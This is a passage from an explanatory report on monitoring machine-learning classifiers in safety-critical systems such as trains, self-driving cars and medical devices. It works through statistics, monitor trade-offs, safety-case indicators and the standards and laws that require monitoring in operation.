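| Obstacles in the next stage | Starting from ignorance | Starting with 90% confidence |
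|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | at least 99.6% |
| 100 | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 9% | at least 92.7% |

Before any use, the last column would have been 90% for a stage of any size, because a bad version might miss the first obstacle. It is therefore safest for a new version to meet its first obstacles on a few trains whose drivers can still brake. Staging lets the railway halt the rollout before a bad version reaches the whole fleet, but it doesn't make the version more reliable.

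### Waymo and the limits of a good average

Waymo's self-driving cars show how far a fleet must drive before its record is useful for judging injury or death rates. According to Kalra and Paddock, the cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, when Waymo was still a Google project, and were involved in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would have had about one reported injury over that distance, so the record was far too short for a useful comparison. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 15 reported injuries but only about 0.2 deaths.

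Waymo has reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers over millions of miles, but it has also recalled its software several times. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Human drivers would have had about 212 reported injuries over that distance, but only about three deaths. That is enough to compare injuries fairly precisely, but even if the fleet had caused no deaths at all, its record would barely show that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers also update such cars and move them to new places as the miles accumulate, so the total doesn't describe one fixed system.

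Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but several of its cars drive into a construction closure on a freeway without hurting anyone. These findings are compatible. Closures are a small part of what the cars encounter, so a car could handle every one badly and still have a good average. Injury counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired car mishandles fewer than 1% of closures, the operator would need about 300 independent encounters with closures without a mistake, however many miles its cars had driven elsewhere.

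## How should a system and its safety case respond to live evidence?

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or a machine acts on it in time, and the time available depends on what the monitor measures. A monitor that checks single outputs may give a train a few seconds to brake. A monitor that tracks the miss rate over weeks is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, but its alarm can prompt the railway to lower the speed limit or take the detector out of service.

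### Responses to an alarm

After an alarm, a self-driving car can stop, switch to a backup component, or carry on more slowly while it alerts the driver to take over. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) consider a simple backup without AI more robust than a second AI model.

Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A train with speed v, reaction delay τ and deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

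d = vτ + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 5 seconds and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, a train needs about 1,280 metres to stop from 120 km/h and about 605 metres from 80 km/h. If fog prevents the detector from recognising obstacles until they are 700 metres away, a limit of 80 km/h lets the train stop in time again without a change to the classifier. But the railway has to impose the limit before an obstacle appears. A train still travelling at 120 km/h when it detects an obstacle 700 metres ahead will hit it at about 87 km/h.

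Handing over to a person takes longer. If a driver who has not been watching the track needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation, the train travels another 333 metres in that time. A handover is therefore a better response to gradually worsening conditions than to an obstacle ahead.

A simpler channel can also run continuously instead of only after an alarm. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that must stop when a worker comes near but keep working when a transport vehicle passes. On deliberately difficult images, the AI detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or 25%. The design adds conventional motion detection, which can detect workers whom the AI misses because they are crouching or carrying a large box, but would presumably miss someone lying still after a fall. Motion detection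 alone also can't distinguish a worker from a vehicle, so it may stop the arm needlessly.

Withdrawing a classifier improves safety only if its replacement is safer. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert again depends on its staff to spot sepsis, and they may have come to rely on the alert. Retraining is usually the slowest response because it needs new labels, so the operator has to do something else in the meantime. The retrained version also starts with no operating record.

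### When a needless stop does harm

Stopping is not always safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that a car braking hard may be hit from behind, which has happened often in road tests of some self-driving vehicles.

A monitor's needless stops can cause more crashes than the monitor prevents, even if few of those stops end in a crash. Suppose a car's classifier makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 traffic situations, and each error causes a crash unless the monitor stops the car. The monitor catches 90% of these errors but also stops the car needlessly in 1% of the other situations. Over 10,000 situations, it prevents 0.9 crashes on average and makes about 100 needless stops. If more than 0.9% of needless stops cause a crash, the car would be safer without the monitor. A gentler response, such as slowing down,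 would probably cause fewer crashes per false alarm, but it might also prevent fewer.

### Judging a monitor by its effect on the system

Developers often judge a monitor as if it were just another classifier, by the share of errors it catches and the share of correct outputs it rejects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, instead compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. They give each outcome a score for safety and a score for progress with the system's task, and average the differences over the test cases:

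- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect classifier − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the classifier's errors would cause without a monitor.

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 train journeys. A journey scores 1 for safety if there is no collision, and 1 for progress if the train arrives on time. Without the monitor, 20 journeys end in a collision. The monitor prevents 12 of these collisions by stopping the train. It also stops 50 other trains needlessly, and following trains run into two of them.

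| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 20 | 10 |
| Safe but late | 0 | 60 |
| Safe and on time | 980 | 930 |

The safety gain is 0.990 − 0.980 = 0.01, the residual hazard is 1 − 0.990 = 0.01, and the availability cost is 0.980 − 0.930 = 0.05. The monitor catches 60% of the dangerous errors but only halves the number of collisions, because it causes two new ones. For each collision avoided overall, five fewer trains are on time.

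Guerin and colleagues found much larger differences in a simulation of a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most runs included an image fault such as smoke or glare. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or objects appeared implausibly.

| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
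|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor dealt with three-quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged by the errors it detected, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. Availability fell so much partly because the car never set off again after stopping, so one early false alarm ended the trip. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which probably made the monitor look more effective than it would be on a road.

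A monitor can reduce safety by rejecting a correct output. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position searched a camera image for landing sites away from roads and buildings, and a monitor checked each candidate site at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone would open a parachute and come down wherever it was, possibly on a road. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on the candidate sites and 0.108 when scored on where the drone would land. The two scores use different scales, so the size of the drop means little, but the second score was sometimes negative because the monitor had rejected good sites.

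### A driving test with 31 silent failures

In October 2025, Yang and Wang reported testing a monitor in a driving simulator. The monitor's one rule was that while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead, the car's detector had to report that pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turned it into a monitoring program.

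The car drove through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult scenarios, the detector failed without giving any sign of a problem. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 99%).

It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for the false alarm rate. At the upper end, about one ordinary scenario in 28 would trigger a false alarm. That could be dangerous if the car braked hard each time, so 100 scenarios are too few to show that the rate is acceptable.

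The detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers identified the failures using the same rule that the monitor checked. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A monitor that receives only the detector's outputs can't detect this error, and it has nothing to check if the detector never reports a pedestrian. The test measured alarms, not collisions, so it doesn't show how much safer the monitor would make the car.

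### When a better controller makes the car less safe

If engineers could measure a monitor once and reuse the result after every update, they would save a lot of testing. Write p for the rate at which the car would crash without the monitor and c for the monitor's coverage, the share of those crashes it prevents. The crash rate with the monitor is then

p(1 − c)

The trouble is that c can change when the controller changes, even if nobody touches the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. The researchers tested five stages of the network's training on 2,400 scenarios, with four levels of traffic. The table compares two of those stages when the number of other vehicles was doubled:

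| | Earlier controller | Later controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later controller crashed 26% less often by itself but 18% more often with the monitor. For the car to be safer with both, coverage would have had to exceed 66%. The later controller was also worse with the monitor at the other three traffic levels. An engineer who assumed the old coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all four levels, but the true average was 0.174.

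Coverage falls if training mostly removes the hazards that the monitor handles well. But crashes increase only if the new controller also gets into more situations that the monitor handles badly. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes in easy situations and 10% in hard ones. A controller that causes 80 easy and 20 hard situations will have 8 + 18 = 26 crashes. If it causes 30 easy and 30 hard situations after training, it will have 3 + 27 = 30 crashes.

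Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur, and they don't estimate how common it is. Their cars were very immature, and without the monitor even the best controller crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so its false alarms couldn't cause accidents. Still, because the effect can occur, a railway that retrains its detector should test the new version together with its monitor, even if the detector has clearly improved.

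### A risk model for a vehicle platoon

The monitors described so far mostly produce a yes-or-no alarm. A dynamic risk model combines such an alarm with other live information. In June 2025, Arshadizadeh and colleagues applied this idea to a platoon, a group of automated vehicles that closely follow a vehicle with a human driver. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes these steps:

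1. A classifier reads a traffic sign and outputs a speed limit.
2. SafeML, the distance-based monitor described earlier, flags the image as unreliable if any of its three colour channels differs significantly from training images of the predicted sign, with a p-value of 0.01 or less.
3. The system enters the flag and the speed limit into a Bayesian network, along with the vehicle's speed, the distances between vehicles and the accuracy of the sensors.
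4. The network calculates the probability of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".
5. The vehicle takes the action assigned to the most probable state. This may be normal driving, slowing down, hard braking or, if the classifier seems unreliable, switching to a simpler cruise control.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable V has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, which are called its parents. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

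Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The researchers ran the network on test images of traffic signs while keeping the distances between vehicles fixed. The table leaves out two intermediate states:

| Speed and SafeML result | Fully safe | Elevated risk | High risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, no flag | 42% | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| Within the limit, flag | 2% | 13% | 22% | 54% |
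| Over the limit, no flag | 10% | 32% | 25% | 4% |
| Over the limit, flag | 3% | 18% | 23% | 42% |

A SafeML flag raised the probability of critical ML failure from 4% to 54%, even though the speed and distances looked normal. Without SafeML, the network could rate "fully safe" as most probable when the classifier had misread the sign and the vehicle was exceeding the real speed limit. But SafeML also flagged images in two cases where the classifier was right. The researchers consider the resulting fallback harmless, but that would depend on how abruptly the closely spaced vehicles slowed down.

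The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not that the probabilities are right. The probabilities come from the network's tables, and the researchers did not compare them with actual failure rates. They are hard to take literally when, with a legal speed and no flag, the network gives the three most dangerous states a combined probability of 32%. The vehicle still drives on normally because "fully safe" is the most probable single state. If the 32% were realistic, a rule that accounted for the severity of each state would probably slow the vehicle down.

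### Claims that live data can contradict

Operators can use the same live evidence to check the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), uses the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might fail. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, while others only undermine the reasons for believing it. For example, a series of missed obstacles could contradict a claim about the miss rate, whereas an unusually foggy winter would cast doubt on whether test results from clearer weather still apply.

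UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, connects claims to live data through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and it belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer valid, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to fix the system or revise the argument. For the railway, such indicators might look like this:

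| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses at most 1% of obstacles | Lower confidence bound on the miss rate | 1% |
| At most 1% of images are foggy | Share of foggy images in the past month | 1% |
| Drivers can take over within ten seconds | Slowest handover in monthly drills | 10 seconds |

The first indicator uses a confidence bound because the raw miss rate would too often cross the threshold by chance. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a 26% chance of missing two or more of the first 100 obstacles. If the railway checks the bound repeatedly, it also needs one of the sequential methods described earlier.

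The second indicator matters because a claim can remain true while the system becomes dangerous. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that meets the assumptions A, the output of the system M must satisfy the guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract's guarantee covers only inputs that meet its assumptions, and Burton's failure rate excludes all others. Suppose the railway's contract assumes clear weather. Its trains encounter 900 obstacles in clear weather and fail to detect 9 of them. In fog, they encounter 100 and fail to detect 30. The failure rate under the contract is 1%, but the trains have failed to detect 3.9% of all obstacles.

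### Requirements in standards

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. In the last stage, developers log their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software and inputs the component will receive. They must also show how they will handle violations of these assumptions once the component is in use.

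AMLAS distinguishes online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its safety requirements during operation. If the component falls short, the wider system needs a way to recover, such as switching to another component or mode. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still suitable. When AMLAS was applied to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, use of the tool revealed a hazard that the original analysis had not listed. The tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. Such a sample would still count as a hit when calculating recall, so online monitoring of recall would not have found the problem.

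ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for continuous monitoring and improvement throughout a vehicle's life, according to Yang and Wang. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that the specification sets out the phases of development but not the safety requirements that the AI must meet.

Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens report on a project that built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. The project team listed 22 ways in which AI could undermine safety and could not show that they had adequately dealt with four of them. One was data drift; monitoring methods existed, but the team had not yet applied them. The team considered concept drift irrelevant because obstacles such as people won't change much during a train's lifetime. But changes to the railway can still affect which objects are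 dangerous, as in the earlier example of branches that could derail lighter locomotives.

### Requirements in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026.

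The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2024 Act put medical devices in the second group but left cars, trains and aircraft mostly to their own sectors' laws, so its monitoring duty would not apply directly to the railway's detector. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A provider could therefore avoid the duty to monitor an old classifier by leaving it unchanged, even if changes in the world around it raised its error rate.

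The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not serious enough to report individually. Manufacturers must also state in advance the method and observation period they will use to detect an increase.

In the United States, the general rules for medical devices also cover devices that use AI. Manufacturers must report, normally within 30 days, deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. These reports depend on somebody noticing the problem, which can take years if a classifier misses a tumour.

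Since 2 February 2026, American device manufacturers' quality systems have also had to follow the international standard ISO 13485. It requires manufacturers to choose suitable statistical techniques for analysing feedback, but it doesn't name any. A law from 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes. A manufacturer can then retrain a model without a new application, as long as the change follows the plan and the new version passes the plan's tests.

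None of these standards and laws prescribes a particular statistical test for a deployed classifier:

| Standard, method or law | Requirement in operation | Who chooses the statistical method |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Indicators linked to claims | The company |
| AMLAS | Online and offline monitoring | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Continuous monitoring | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring plan and incident reports | The provider |
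| EU Medical Device Regulation | Reports of statistically significant increases | The manufacturer, in advance |
| US medical device rules | Incident reports and analysis of feedback | The manufacturer |

This flexibility is reasonable, since a sepsis model and a train's detector get different labels at different speeds. But it lets two manufacturers meet the same requirement with very different chances of noticing a decline. Those chances depend heavily on how many positive cases each manufacturer checks, as the earlier comparison of one-week and ten-week windows showed. Regulators could reduce the difference between manufacturers without prescribing a test by requiring each one to state how large a decline its monitoring can detect, and how soon.
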